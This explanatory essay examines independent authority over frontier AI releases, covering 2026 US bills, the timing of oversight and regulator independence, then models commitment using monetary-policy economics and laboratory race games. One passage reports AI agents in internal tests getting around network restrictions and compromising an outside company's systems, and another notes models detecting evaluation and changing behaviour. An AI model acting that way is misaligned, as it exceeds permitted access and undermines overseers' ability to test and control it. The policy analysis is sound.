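# Independent authority over frontier AI releases and whether it can withstand competition

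## What would it mean for an independent body to decide when a frontier model is trained or released?

A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models of its time. A few companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, train these models and are known in the field as laboratories. For most of their history, each laboratory has decided for itself when to train a new model and when to release it to the public. During 2026, legislators, researchers and the head of one laboratory proposed giving part of that decision to an outside body, much as many governments gave control of interest rates to central banks. Such a body would hold release authority, meaning the power to delay, refuse or reverse a training run, a model's use inside the company, or its release. This goes well beyond testing a model and publishing an opinion about it.

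Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, argued in June 2026 for blocking or reversing any release that fails safety standards, according to *Final Authority in AI Governance* (2026). By early December, *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) counted three serious proposals in the US Congress: the SAFE AI Act (still a discussion draft), the MONITOR Act and the FRONTIER Act. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. Congress has passed none of them. The harder question is whether any such body could keep refusing a company while that company's competitors carry on.

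### Two laboratories

Suppose Laboratory A has just finished a model. Its own tests show that the model can, with little human help, find and exploit flaws in the software that runs power grids. The engineers think they can build adequate safeguards but want three more months. Laboratory B is two months from finishing a model that is about as capable.

If A releases today, it has the market to itself for two months. If A spends three months on safeguards and B does not, B releases first and A follows a month later. If both spend the three months, A still releases two months before B and loses only three months of sales. How much A loses by waiting therefore depends largely on what B will do, which A does not know. The public benefit also depends on B. If B will release without safeguards whatever happens, A's three-month wait delays the sale of the dangerous capability by only two months.

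Today the decision rests first with A's management. Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, a Safety Advisory Group of company leaders recommends safeguards, the company's leadership approves or rejects the recommendation, and a board committee oversees the result. Fortune (2025) reported that the same version allowed OpenAI to consider releasing a model it rated a "critical risk" if a rival had already released a similar one. In the invented case, B's release in two months would meet that condition. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* reported in August 2026 that OpenAI had begun rewriting the document, so the clause may not survive.

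There is a decent argument for leaving the decision with A. *Final Authority in AI Governance* points out that the developer often knows more than anyone downstream about how the tests work, where the internal danger thresholds lie and how the training went, and that it can act before a dangerous function spreads. Hatheway (2026), in *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models*, objects that a safety regime which depends on who happens to be chief executive "is not a safety regime". Both points seem right, because A's managers know the most about the model and also lose the most by holding it back.

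The other candidates include a committee of A's board, outside testers with a contractual veto, a body funded by the whole industry, and a government regulator. In June 2026 the White House took the role without a statute defining it. OpenAI restricted its new model, GPT-5.6 Sol, to roughly 20 customers the Trump administration had approved, and said it did not want this to become the long-term default (Gorge News Center, *OpenAI limits its latest ChatGPT product to Trump-approved customers during cybersecurity review*, 2026). Representative Lori Trahan, the FRONTIER Act's author, said the arrangement had no law, process, or oversight.

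### Four decisions, and which of them anyone can undo

Release is only the most visible of the decisions an outside body might take over.

The decision to start a training run comes before the decision to release a model. A company can halt a run partway or never begin it, but loses time and money by doing so. In August 2026, OpenAI paused one kind of training for two weeks and kept its largest planned run on hold, The Free Press Journal reported. Training may cause harm before anyone uses the resulting model, and halting the run afterwards does not undo that harm. Between May and July 2026, AI agents (models that act over many steps without a human directing each one) in OpenAI's internal training and security tests got around network restrictions and compromised parts of the systems of Hugging Face, an outside company. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) describes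 the incident.

Internal deployment, the use of a model inside the company that built it, is harder to judge. The company can switch the model off at any time, but it keeps the work the model has done, and that work may include a good part of the next model. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Mehta Moreno and colleagues, 2026) observes that laboratories increasingly use their best models to automate AI research, under limited outside oversight. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) notes that a drug company must send its trial protocols to the US Food and Drug Administration before and during testing, whereas an AI developer's legal duties mostly begin when it releases a system to outsiders.

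A regulator that only forbids release leaves Laboratory A free to spend the three months using the dangerous model to build its successor. The commentator Andrew Curran, quoted in thezvi's *White House Will Ad Hoc Decide Who Can Individually Access GPT-5.6*, made this complaint about the restrictions on GPT-5.6. He said the policy slows releases but not training, so the gap between what the public has and what the laboratories have will grow.

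When a company releases a model as a service, it runs the model on its own computers and customers send it requests. The company can later cut off access, but it cannot undo what customers did before then. It can also release the model in stages or to selected customers, and *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) treats such intermediate strategies as suited to different levels of risk. An outside body could therefore approve a limited release, rather than only allow or refuse a full one.

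Once a company publishes a model's weights, no order to the company can recall the copies. The weights are the numbers that training produces, and anyone with a copy and enough computing power can run the model without the company's help or knowledge. The House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) calls such models "difficult to control once released" and lists irreversible release as a separate gap in British law. Rosenbacke and colleagues add that once the weights are public "there is no company for a supervisor to sit inside".

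A body with release authority faces a trade-off over when to decide. Refusing a training run prevents the most, but the body has to rely mostly on forecasts because there is no finished model to test. Just before a model's weights are published, the evidence is about as good as it will get, but a mistaken approval can't be reversed. Laboratories have started to move their own reviews earlier. According to The Free Press Journal's *'We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity'*, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in September 2026 that the older safety frameworks dealt mainly with finished models. He said the company now writes a "safety case", an explicit argument that a run is safe, before training runs that it expects to raise capabilities substantially.

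Proposals for outside control differ on when the outside body would step in. MONITOR would require approval before release. Under SAFE, government evaluators would test models before internal deployment too. Rosenbacke and colleagues would have an outside supervisor stop developers from starting a training run above a set amount of computing, releasing a model above a set capability, or letting autonomous agents operate outside a sealed test environment. A could still use its model in-house under this proposal, provided the model stayed inside that environment.

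### How much authority

Bodies also differ in what they can do when they disagree with the laboratory. Their powers form a ladder, from weakest to strongest:

- Advise. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations, which the company's leadership may reject.
- Test and report. The UK's AI Security Institute examines models that laboratories choose to show it, and the Commons committee states plainly that it "is not a regulator".
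- Delay. The Trump administration got OpenAI to put off the general launch of GPT-5.6, under a review framework that The Indian Express' *OpenAI set to launch most capable GPT model after delayed rollout* describes as voluntary.
- Refuse. No US federal statute creates this power for AI models in general; the bills that would do so "have yet to become law", as Tam, in *Emerging Frontier AI Safety Requirements*, put it in November 2026.
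- Withdraw. On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to provide two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, to any foreign person, and Anthropic concluded that it had to shut them down for everyone.

The Commerce Department is on the top rung, although nobody is formally on the rung below, because it used an export control power that Congress did not write with AI releases in mind. Rasser (2026), in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, counts 18 days before the public regained access to Fable 5 and calls the emergency export controls a blunt tool.

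In practice, delaying a release and refusing it are already hard to tell apart. *OpenAI to release new frontier AI model* (Nair, 2026) cites an Axios report, based on one unnamed source, that the Commerce Department had approved the broad launch of GPT-5.6. If a company waits for an official's approval, the official can presumably withhold it. Hyperdimensional's *What Should Be Done*, by a former White House staffer who worked on the administration's AI strategy, calls the arrangement a de facto licensing regime in which nobody knows the requirements for a licence.

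How long the body can delay a release also matters. The executive order behind the framework provides for government access to a model for up to thirty days before release (De Mooy, 2026, *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*). In the invented case, the thirty days would end with two months of work on the safeguards remaining. A body limited to such a window could find and confirm the danger in A's model but could not delay the release until the safeguards were ready.

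Even so, the lower rungs are useful when the body can also move to a higher one. Rosenbacke and colleagues take from the theory of regulation the point that a warning has little force if the company knows no order will follow.

### Independent of whom?

A body can be independent of some parties and not others, so it makes more sense to ask whom it is independent of than whether it is independent. Laboratory A's management, the wider industry, the government of the day, and foreign states might all want to influence a decision about A. A competing laboratory gains if the body holds A back, and so might a rival country. The body therefore needs protection from people who want a refusal as well as from people who want a release.

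The body's independence depends partly on who appoints its members. A's management could choose agreeable members, while a joint choice by the industry would give B a say over A. When the White House was considering a working group of executives and officials to design model reviews, Hatheway objected that a group "co-designed with the companies being reviewed" could not count as independent. Letting the president alone choose the members would answer that objection, but the body would then depend on the president.

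Dismissal can undo a careful appointment. In 2026 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the US government's testing office, got a new head who had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic, and senior officials fired him within days, according to Hyperdimensional. As a government office, it was fairly independent of the laboratories, at least on paper, but it had little independence from the administration in power. An evaluator embedded in a laboratory can be independent of the government but not of the laboratory, if the laboratory can end its contract.

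Rosenbacke and colleagues want all participating laboratories to pay into a common fund, run by a separate body, so that no laboratory directly pays the people who scrutinise it. This would stop a laboratory from cutting off its own examiners, but they would still depend on the industry as a whole, which could let the fund shrink. Funding the examiners through taxes would remove that dependence but give the legislature control of their budget.

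Information is probably the hardest of the five to secure, because rules about hiring or pay cannot supply it. Hatheway reports that private owners hold nearly 80 per cent of the world's AI computing power and that most researchers able to evaluate frontier systems work for the laboratories that build them. The UK institute sees new models before release only if the laboratories cooperate. Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, reports that the British government proposed a clause in October 2026 that would let it inspect and test AI companies anywhere in the world. Even full access would leave a problem, because recent models can detect that they are being tested and change their behaviour. This difficulty is central to Rost's (2026) *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*. A's own managers may know little more than the regulator on that point.

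The last part is the mandate, which tells the body what to protect and what to ignore. De Mooy wants the US government to publish the thresholds that trigger a review, because without them a decision rests on relationships and often on politics. The mandate itself can also create pressure to approve a model. Hatheway quotes the administration's stated aim of "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance". Officials told to pursue that aim alongside public safety would have a reason to approve A's model even if nobody pressed them to.

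Statutes tend to cover only part of what independence requires. Two California laws of September 2026 bar auditors from examining an AI company if a financial, business or employment interest could be expected to impair their objectivity, and from assigning anyone who was responsible for the matter under audit within the previous 12 months, according to Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors*. These are sensible rules against influence from the company, but an auditor could satisfy all of them and still be vulnerable to pressure from the governor.

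### Two kinds of competitive pressure

Laboratory A's managers feel commercial pressure because they expect to lose customers, investors and staff if they wait and B does not. Rosenbacke and colleagues cite an estimate that Anthropic alone entered computing agreements worth up to $517 billion in the eleven months to August 2026, many of them lasting years. A company with financial commitments that large cannot easily leave a finished model unsold for three months.

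Governments feel geopolitical pressure, the fear that another state will gain a military or economic lead. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published in November 2026, rightly treats the commercial and national perspectives separately. If Laboratories A and B are in the same country, one body can make both of them wait. A then no longer has to guess what B will do, which removes much of the commercial reason to rush. But that body can do nothing about Laboratory C in a rival country. According to Rosenbacke and colleagues, Amodei concedes that a perceived need to stay ahead of China limits how far democracies can slow down. In June, Curran estimated that Chinese models were roughly nine months behind and expected staggered American releases to let them catch up.

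The rival state may have its own reasons for holding models back. The Indian Express reported that Chinese authorities have met leading technology firms about possibly restricting foreign access to China's most advanced models. But export limits would not slow the training of C's next model, and an American official deciding on A's release could not count on restraint in that training.

The two pressures also reach different people. Commercial pressure falls first on managers, who would no longer make the decision after a transfer. Geopolitical pressure falls on the government, which in most of the proposals would appoint the new decision-makers, pay them and write their mandate. A would have every reason to tell that government that its lost sales are a loss to the nation. Rosenbacke and colleagues remark that rules "do not eliminate discretion; they relocate it", and moving the decision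 might similarly shift the pressure to whoever now has to decide, rather than remove it. After the transfer, B is still two months behind, A's investors still want their money back, and C is still training.

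## Why would anyone give a decision away in order to keep a promise?

Giving away the decision to release a model may be useful even if the new owner faces the same pressure to release it. The main argument for this comes from economics and starts from the observation that people can gain by having fewer choices.

Thomas Schelling, in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), gave the example of a company's legal "right" to be sued. Nobody wants to be sued, but a company that nobody could sue would struggle to borrow, because lenders would have no reason to expect their money back. Schelling also described a kidnapper who would like to free his captive but fears that the captive will go to the police. The captive would gladly promise silence, but the kidnapper cannot trust the promise, because the captive will have every reason to break it once he is free. Schelling suggested that the captive give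 the kidnapper something to blackmail him with. Doing so is a form of precommitment, an act today that removes or penalises a choice one expects to be tempted by later.

Jon Elster took the best-known case from Homer in *Ulysses and the Sirens* (1979). Ulysses knew that the Sirens' song would make him steer for the rocks, so he had his sailors plug their ears with wax, tie him to the mast, and tie him tighter if he begged to be let go. The sailors could have untied him, so the plan also depended on their not hearing the song. Ulysses was delegating, which means handing a decision to an agent with different incentives. Elster later doubted how well the story fits politics, where the people who write a constitution are often binding somebody else. A government that sets up an independent regulator mostly binds its successors, who did not ask for the constraint.

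### Plans that stop being the best plan

Ulysses expected to lose his judgement. *Rules Rather than Discretion* (Kydland and Prescott, 1977) showed that a government whose judgement never fails can also have trouble keeping to its plans. One example in the paper is a flood plain. The government would prefer that nobody build there, and announces that it will not put up dams or levees. People would build elsewhere if they believed this, but they can see that protecting the houses will be sensible once they exist. So they build there, and the army engineers then put up the dams.

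Patents pose the same problem. The government wants to promise inventors a monopoly to encourage their work, but once an invention exists, society does best if everyone may copy it. Kydland and Prescott also mention the oil companies of their day. People who wanted to tax away the companies' "excessive" profits argued, correctly, that the tax could not affect investments already made. But companies that expect such taxes invest less in new supplies.

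Economists call this time inconsistency, meaning that the best plan to announce today is no longer the best one to carry out later. It arises because people act today on what they expect the government to do tomorrow. When the government makes its plan, it considers both the direct effect of tomorrow's policy and its effect on how people behave today. By tomorrow, that behaviour is in the past, so a government that chooses again counts only the direct effect. It will depart from its plan unless the effect on earlier behaviour was zero or made no difference to anyone's welfare.

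The government in this story takes the whole future into account each time it chooses, so it is not short-sighted. It also need not favor one group over another. Stokey (2003), in *"Rules vs. Discretion" After Twenty-Five Years*, stresses that the problem appears even in a society of identical households. Kydland and Prescott want to take discretion away from policymakers, but not because they think policymakers are "stupid or evil".

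This weakens one argument for leaving release decisions with a laboratory, that its managers are competent and mean well. Suppose Laboratory A promises in January to hold back any model whose safeguards are not ready. The promise attracts staff and customers and earns A some patience from legislators. By June the model is finished, and A already has these benefits. Competent, well-meaning managers could then decide that releasing the model is now best, and anyone who foresaw this in January would have trusted the promise less.

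### The inflation example in numbers

Kydland and Prescott's main example was inflation. Barro and Gordon (1981), in *A Positive Theory of Monetary Policy in a Natural-Rate Model*, developed it into a model that much of the later work on central banks builds on. A common textbook form has two equations. The first describes the economy:

y = yₙ + π − πᵉ

Here y is output and yₙ is its natural level, where it settles when inflation matches expectations. Inflation is π, and πᵉ is the inflation people expected when they agreed their wages and prices. All four are in per cent. If inflation is one point higher than expected, labour is cheaper for firms than planned, so they hire more and output rises one point above its natural level. Expected inflation has no effect on output.

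The second equation describes what society wants:

L = ½π² + ½λ(y − yₙ − k)²

L is a loss, so lower is better. The first term penalises any inflation other than zero. The second penalises any gap between output and a target k points above the natural level. k is positive because something, such as taxes on work, keeps the natural level lower than people would like. The weight λ (lambda) measures how much society cares about output relative to inflation. Squaring makes a large miss count for much more than a small one, and the halves only simplify the algebra.

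With λ = 0.5 and k = 4, substituting the first equation into the second gives L = ½π² + ¼(π − πᵉ − 4)².

Suppose the government promises zero inflation, people believe it, and the government keeps the promise. Then π and πᵉ are both zero, output is at its natural level, which is four points below the target, and the loss is ¼ × 16 = 4.

Now suppose people believe the promise but the government is free to choose again. The first bit of inflation adds almost nothing to the loss, because the penalty grows with the square of inflation, and it raises output, which is well below the target. Setting the derivative of the loss to zero gives the government's best choice, π = (πᵉ + 4)/3. With πᵉ = 0, this is about 1.33 per cent. Output rises by 1.33 points and the loss falls to about 2.67, so the government does better by breaking the promise than by keeping it.

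But the people who set wages can do the same calculation. If they expect 1.33 per cent, the government's best choice becomes 1.78. If they expect that, it becomes 1.93. Expectations settle at 2 per cent (in general, at λk), where the government's best choice is the inflation people already expect. Output is then back at its natural level, and the loss is 2 for the inflation plus 4 for the missing output, or 6 in total. Everyone would prefer the loss of 4 that comes with a kept promise. Barro and Gordon describe discretion as a rule that gives no guarantees about the government's future behaviour, and in this example the lack of a guarantee adds 2 to the loss every year.

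### Appointing someone who minds inflation more

Rogoff (1985), in *The Optimal Degree of Commitment to an Intermediate Monetary Target*, proposed appointing a central banker who puts "too large" a weight on inflation by society's standards. If the banker's λ in the example is 0.1 instead of 0.5, the banker is still tempted, but much less, and inflation settles at 0.1 × 4 = 0.4 per cent. Society still judges the result by its own λ of 0.5, so the loss is ½ × 0.16 + 4 = 4.08. That is nearly as good as the kept promise, and people only have to know the banker's preferences to expect low inflation, without having to believe a promise.

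The drawback is a weaker response to shocks. Suppose that every year, after people have agreed their wages, a shock such as a bad harvest or an oil discovery takes away or adds three points of output, with equal odds. In a bad year, a government with λ = 0.5 would let inflation rise one point above its usual level, and output would end two points below natural. The banker, with λ = 0.1, lets inflation rise by only 0.27 points, and output ends 2.73 points below. Society would have preferred a stronger response, which is why Rogoff finds that the ideal banker's extra weight on inflation is large but finite. In this example the best λ is about 0.14, and a banker who cared only about inflation would do worse than one with a λ of 0.14 or 0.1. The same presumably applies to AI. A regulator who refused every model would never give in to pressure, but would also block a model that could have helped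 defend the power grid.

Walsh (1995), in *Optimal Contracts for Central Bankers*, found a way to avoid this drawback, at least in theory. The government hires a banker who shares society's preferences, then ties the banker's rewards to realised inflation. If the contract takes away λk = 2 units for each point of inflation, average inflation falls to zero. Because the penalty per point is constant, it lowers the average without changing how the banker responds to a shock. Lars Svensson's *Optimal Inflation Targets, 'Conservative' Central Banks, and Linear Inflation Contracts* gets the same result by giving the banker an inflation target below the one society wants. Here the target would be minus 2 per cent, which the banker would overshoot by exactly two points.

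| Who decides | Average inflation | Loss with no shocks | Average loss with shocks of ±3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government with discretion (λ = 0.5) | 2% | 6 | 7.5 |
| Inflation-averse banker (λ = 0.1) | 0.4% | 4.08 | 5.98 |
| Banker who cares only about inflation (λ = 0) | 0% | 4 | 6.25 |
| Banker with society's λ and a penalty contract | 0% | 4 | 5.5 |

The contract is clearly better, but it requires a result that both parties can measure. Statistical offices publish inflation figures every month, but no one publishes the number of disasters that a refused AI model would have caused, so it's hard to see what a contract for an AI regulator would pay for.

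Susanne Lohmann suggested in 1992 that the government keep the right to overrule an inflation-averse banker, but incur a penalty for using it. In a year without shocks, when people expect 0.4 per cent inflation, overruling a banker with λ = 0.1 would save the government about 0.85 units of loss. In a year with a three-point fall in output, it would save about 2.4. If the penalty is 3 units, the government leaves the banker alone in both years. But after a six-point fall in output, so rare that nobody allowed for it when setting wages, overruling the banker would save about 4.8 units, so the threat is credible. The banker therefore raises inflation just enough that overruling would save no more than the penalty. The size of the penalty matters, because at half a unit the government would be tempted to overrule the banker even in years without shocks, and at ten units it would not do so even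 after the six-point fall.

A government might also manage without a banker, by protecting its reputation. Barro and Gordon (1983), in *Rules, Discretion and Reputation in a Model of Monetary Policy*, point out that because the government deals with the public year after year, the fear of losing trust can partly replace a formal rule. Suppose that after a broken promise people expect 2 per cent inflation for one year before they trust the government again. By breaking a promise of zero inflation, the government gains 4 − 2.67 = 1.33 units this year and loses 6 − 4 = 2 units next year. It will keep its word if it gives next year's losses at least two-thirds the weight of this year's. If an election is near and it gives them a weight of only 0.4, the lowest inflation rate it can credibly promise is 0.5 per cent. In Barro and Gordon's own model, results also lie between the ideal rule and pure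 discretion, and get closer to discretion as policymakers care less about the future. Reputation would also be a weak restraint on a laboratory that thought a single release might decide who wins the whole market.

### Who stops the government from taking the power back?

A central banker can still hear the government's demands, unlike Ulysses' sailors, who had wax in their ears when he begged to be untied. The legislature that wrote the banker's contract can also rewrite it.

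McCallum (1995), in *Two Fallacies Concerning Central Bank Independence*, objected to the whole line of work on this ground. If there is no way to make a binding promise, the government and the central bank can't make one together either. A contract between them will "merely relocate" the motive to break the promise. McCallum also denied that a central bank without a binding device must give in to the temptation. A banker who understands that attempts at surprise inflation bring only 2 per cent inflation and no extra output can stop making them and still respond to shocks.

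Jensen (1997), in *Credibility of Optimal Monetary Delegation*, put the relocation argument into a formal model in which the government can reconsider its choice of banker. To apply this to the penalty contract, suppose first that the government can change the penalty freely once people have fixed their wages. It will scrap the penalty, and because people expect this, inflation will be 2 per cent with a loss of 6, the same as without delegation. If changing the penalty instead adds the square of the change to the government's loss, the government cuts the penalty from 2 to 1.5 and inflation settles at 0.5 per cent. If the added loss is three times as large for any given change, inflation settles at 0.2 per cent. Raising it further brings inflation closer to zero, but no finite added loss holds the government to the original contract.

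Jensen also found, less expectedly, that costs of reappointment improve the bad outcomes but make the best policy less credible. Reputation works through fear of a year of distrust, and the cost reduces that punishment even more than it reduces the gain from breaking the promise. Without any cost of changing the contract, breaking the promise gains 1.33 units and the year of distrust is 2 units worse than a kept promise, so the government keeps to zero inflation if it values next year at least two-thirds as much as this year. With a cost equal to the square of the change, the gain falls to 0.33 units and the punishment to about 0.38, so the government must value next year nearly 0.9 times as much as this year before it will keep its word.

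Bilbiie (2006), in *Deus ex machina*, goes further and argues that the government would never write the ideal contract. The only contract that fits its incentives reproduces the discretionary outcome, and making the contract harder to revise only postpones the problem unless the government is infinitely averse to revising it. Bilbiie thinks the argument extends to any case where someone proposes delegation as the cure for time inconsistency, which would include AI releases. He still thinks his results strengthen the case for central bank independence and for building a reputation, because a contract that the government designs and can redesign does so little.

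### Making reversal slow, public and costly

The relocation argument is sound if taking the power back is as easy as breaking the original promise, but taking it back is usually harder. A finance minister who sets interest rates can cut them before an election with a signature. If an independent bank sets them, the minister has to dismiss its governor or get a new law through the legislature, and either takes time and draws attention.

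Kydland and Prescott had already seen this. They wanted rules simple enough that everyone would notice a departure, and institutions that made the rules slow to change. They suggested, among other things, that Congress pass monetary rules that take effect only after two years. Such a delay more or less removes the temptation to create surprise inflation, which Jensen's costs cannot do. Surprise inflation works only on people who have already fixed their wages, and if most of them renegotiate within two years, a change announced that far ahead surprises hardly anyone. For Laboratory A, whose dispute with a regulator would concern three months, even a one-year delay before a repeal took effect would outlast the dispute.

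Kydland and Prescott deliberately left a loophole in this. They would have made the rules slow to change "in all but emergency situations", so whoever may declare an emergency gets the discretion back. An administration that regarded a rival country's new model as an emergency could use the same loophole.

Economists still disagree about how much it helps to make delegation costly to reverse. Driffill and Rotondi, in *Delegation of Monetary Policy*, study a government that pays a cost for sacking one central banker and appointing another, and conclude that delegation lets a wider class of economies sustain zero inflation. That is hard to reconcile with Jensen's finding that such costs damage the credibility of the best policy. The answer evidently depends on details of the models, which is a reason not to rely too heavily on either result.

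Commitment can also be a matter of degree. In *An Investigation of the Gains from Commitment in Monetary Policy*, Schaumburg and Tambalotti (2003) model a policymaker who gives in to temptation with some fixed probability. Suppose the government in the example promises zero inflation and breaks its word one year in ten, at random. People then expect about 0.14 per cent inflation, and the average loss is 4.14, so the promise still delivers over nine-tenths of the benefit. The same failure rate would be much worse for a decision where one failure is irreversible, such as publishing a dangerous model's weights.

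Perfect commitment might not even be desirable. King (2004), in *The Institutions of Monetary Policy*, argues that a society cannot bind its future collective decisions and should not want to, since later generations will know things the present one does not. Kydland and Prescott are less concerned about such limits, and note that a majority, say of workers, might rationally choose a constitution that stops it from seizing the wealth of capitalists, even though it would some day like to. People who feel safe from seizure save more, and the extra capital raises wages, which leaves the majority better off.

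### What has to be true for delegation to work

Somebody has to act on the promise before the time comes to keep it. In the inflation model, the people who agree wages do this, and without them the government would gain nothing by being believed. Laboratory A's staff and customers could do the same, though it is much less clear how strongly their decisions depend on what they expect A to do.

The case for delegation also assumes that the temptation exists and runs in a known direction. Alan Blinder argued, as Bilbiie reports, that real policymakers do not try to push output above its natural level. That would set k to zero and remove the inflation problem, although Bilbiie replies that policymakers would still respond badly to shocks. *Optimal Contracts and Inflation Targets Revisited* reconsiders the older theory because central banks have more recently had to worry about expected inflation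 being too low as well as too high. A banker chosen for hating inflation is the wrong person when inflation is too low. Most proposals for an AI body assume that whoever controls a release will be too ready to approve it, but an official who is blamed for accidents and never for delays might well be too reluctant.

Giving a decision away helps keep a promise only if the agent is less tempted to break it than the person who delegates, and controls the outcome. The banker in the economic model sets inflation directly, but an AI regulator would depend on the laboratory for much of what it knows about the AI model it is judging. The delegator must also lose more by taking the power back than they would gain by giving in to the temptation, or the process must take so long that the temptation has passed.

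Finally, the model has only one government. If it keeps its promise of zero inflation, it gives up some extra output for a year, but no other government gains that output. If Laboratory A gave up sales, at least some of them would go to Laboratory B.

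## Does delegation still work when the pressure comes from rivals?

A two-player game shows what changes when Laboratory B can take the sales that Laboratory A gives up. Each laboratory has a model whose safeguards are not ready and chooses whether to wait or release early. The table lists A's payoff first and B's second. A payoff covers everything the owners care about, including sales, reputation and their own share of the harm from any accident.

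| | B waits | B releases early |
|---|---|---|
| A waits | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| A releases early | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If A waits, B gets 4 by releasing and 3 by waiting. If A releases, B gets 1 by releasing and 0 by waiting. B therefore releases no matter what it expects A to do, and A reasons the same way about B. Both end up with 1, although they could have had 3 each if both had waited. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

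Suppose A hands its decision to a cautious body that always waits, is never tempted to do otherwise, and can't have its power taken back. This body is a better delegate than any real central bank. B still gets 4 by releasing and 3 by waiting, so it releases, and A's payoff falls from 1 to 0. A believable promise changes how wage-setters behave in the inflation model, but here it only assures B that it will have the market to itself. Rosenbacke and colleagues expect the same of a real pause: a company that stops while the others continue could lose years of work and its place at the frontier, without making the world any safer.

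### A danger that falls on the releaser too

Suppose the payoff from releasing alone is 2 instead of 4, because the model is dangerous enough to hurt the company that releases it. If A's cautious body is sure to wait, B gets 3 by waiting and 2 by releasing, so B waits too. A has raised its payoff from 1 to 3 by delegating its decision.

A still needed the body. Without it, B might expect A to release, and would then get 1 by releasing and 0 by waiting. Both laboratories waiting is a stable outcome, but so is both releasing, which makes this an assurance game, or stag hunt. If B thinks A will wait with probability p, waiting is worth 3p to B and releasing is worth 2p + (1 − p). B therefore waits when p is above one half, meaning it thinks A's body is more likely than not to make A wait. If releasing alone were worth 2.9 instead of 2, B would have to be about 91 per cent sure.

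In general, a commitment by A to wait will lead B to wait if B can see and believe it, and if B prefers waiting to releasing once it is certain that A will wait. If B would rather release, making A's commitment firmer only makes B's release more profitable. B's payoffs when A releases matter only for whether B would have waited without a commitment from A.

### Which game are the laboratories in?

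People who write about AI races disagree about that condition, and much of their disagreement is about who bears the danger. In the model in *To regulate or not* (2019), developers who skip safety work move faster and save its cost, but they alone bear the risk. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) assumes instead that a catastrophe would hit everyone. It concludes that because the loss appears in every player's payoff, it drops out of their calculations, and they all race for fear of coming second.

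The two-laboratory prisoner's dilemma shows when this argument holds if we subtract a shared harm of 2 from each laboratory's payoff whenever either releases. If A releases, B gets −1 by releasing and −2 by waiting. B suffers the harm either way, so it releases however large the harm is. But if A is certain to wait, B gets 2 by releasing and 3 by waiting, because waiting then avoids the harm. So the argument holds for a laboratory that expects its rival to release anyway, provided a second release adds no further danger, but fails if the rival has credibly committed to wait and the shared harm exceeds 1.

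*Against racing to AGI* (2025) disputes the other payoffs. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that matches people at most mental work.) The paper presents the case for racing as a prisoner's dilemma, then argues that supporters of racing overestimate the prize and that racing makes opponents more likely to race too. Its payoff tables only rank the outcomes, so they can't be used to work out how large the danger must be.

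Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, try to find that threshold for two states competing to build superintelligence, AI that greatly exceeds people in nearly all economically relevant work. Each state either pauses, which removes the danger, or races, which carries a 15 per cent risk of catastrophe. The result depends on the size of the leader's lead, the advantage of winning, the uncertainty about whether anyone can build superintelligence, and the harm from losing control of it. When the two states are nearly level and consider that harm small, both race. If they consider it larger, they face the assurance game, and if they consider it very large, both pause without needing any assurance. In a lopsided case, the leader pauses and the laggard races, hoping to overtake. The assumption that a pause removes all danger favours pausing. The paper is a preprint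 that has not been peer reviewed, and two of its seven authors are at the Future of Life Institute, which has called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence.

*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) quotes some evidence from the laboratories' own leaders. In January 2026 an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind whether he would advocate a pause if he knew that every competitor would pause too. "I think so," he said, and Amodei agreed, saying "I would prefer that." Amodei's preference fits both the prisoner's dilemma and the assurance game, since 3 beats 1 in each. Hassabis's answer comes closer to testing which game they are in, because the question took the rivals' pause as given. But a chief executive in a prisoner's dilemma would have good reason to say the same, in the hope that the others would stop. Amodei added that it is "very hard to have an enforceable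 agreement". He seems to be worried about something nearer to the prisoner's dilemma, because enforcement matters much less in an assurance game, where the parties mostly need to see what the others are doing.

The answer may also depend on which risk a model poses. If strangers use A's model to attack power grids, most of the harm falls on people who have nothing to do with A, whereas losing control of the model endangers A itself. One laboratory's commitment would therefore be more likely to get rivals to follow when the risk is loss of control than when it is ordinary misuse, though regulators have to worry about both.

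### What kind of delegate would a company choose?

In the 1980s economists began to study what kind of manager owners would hire to compete for them if rivals could see the choice. John Vickers, in *Delegation and the Theory of the Firm* (1985), and Chaim Fershtman and Kenneth Judd, in *Equilibrium Incentives in Oligopoly* (1987), found that owners who want only profit can sometimes earn more by hiring a manager who wants something else, such as sales.

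Suppose two firms, A and B, sell the same product, and the profit on each unit is 12 minus the total number of units they both sell. If each firm maximizes its own profit, each sells 4 units at a profit of 4 per unit and earns 16. Now A's owners publicly promise their manager a bonus of 3 for every unit sold, and cut the manager's salary so that total pay is unchanged. The manager sells 6 units. Because B expects this, its most profitable response is to cut back to 3 units, so A earns 18 and B earns 9.

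B's owners can do the same. If each firm sets the bonus that is best against the other's, both bonuses are 2.4, and each firm sells 4.8 units and earns 11.52. Both would have earned more if neither had hired an aggressive manager.

Fershtman and Judd found that when firms compete on price, a firm can gain by appointing a cautious delegate, one who will charge more than the firm itself would. Suppose each firm has no costs and sells 12 units, minus twice its own price, plus its rival's price. Without delegates, both charge 4 and earn 32. If firm A appoints a delegate committed to charging 4.29, firm B raises its own price to 4.07. A's profit rises to about 32.1 and B's to about 33.2. A profits from its caution because B raises its price too, although B gains more.

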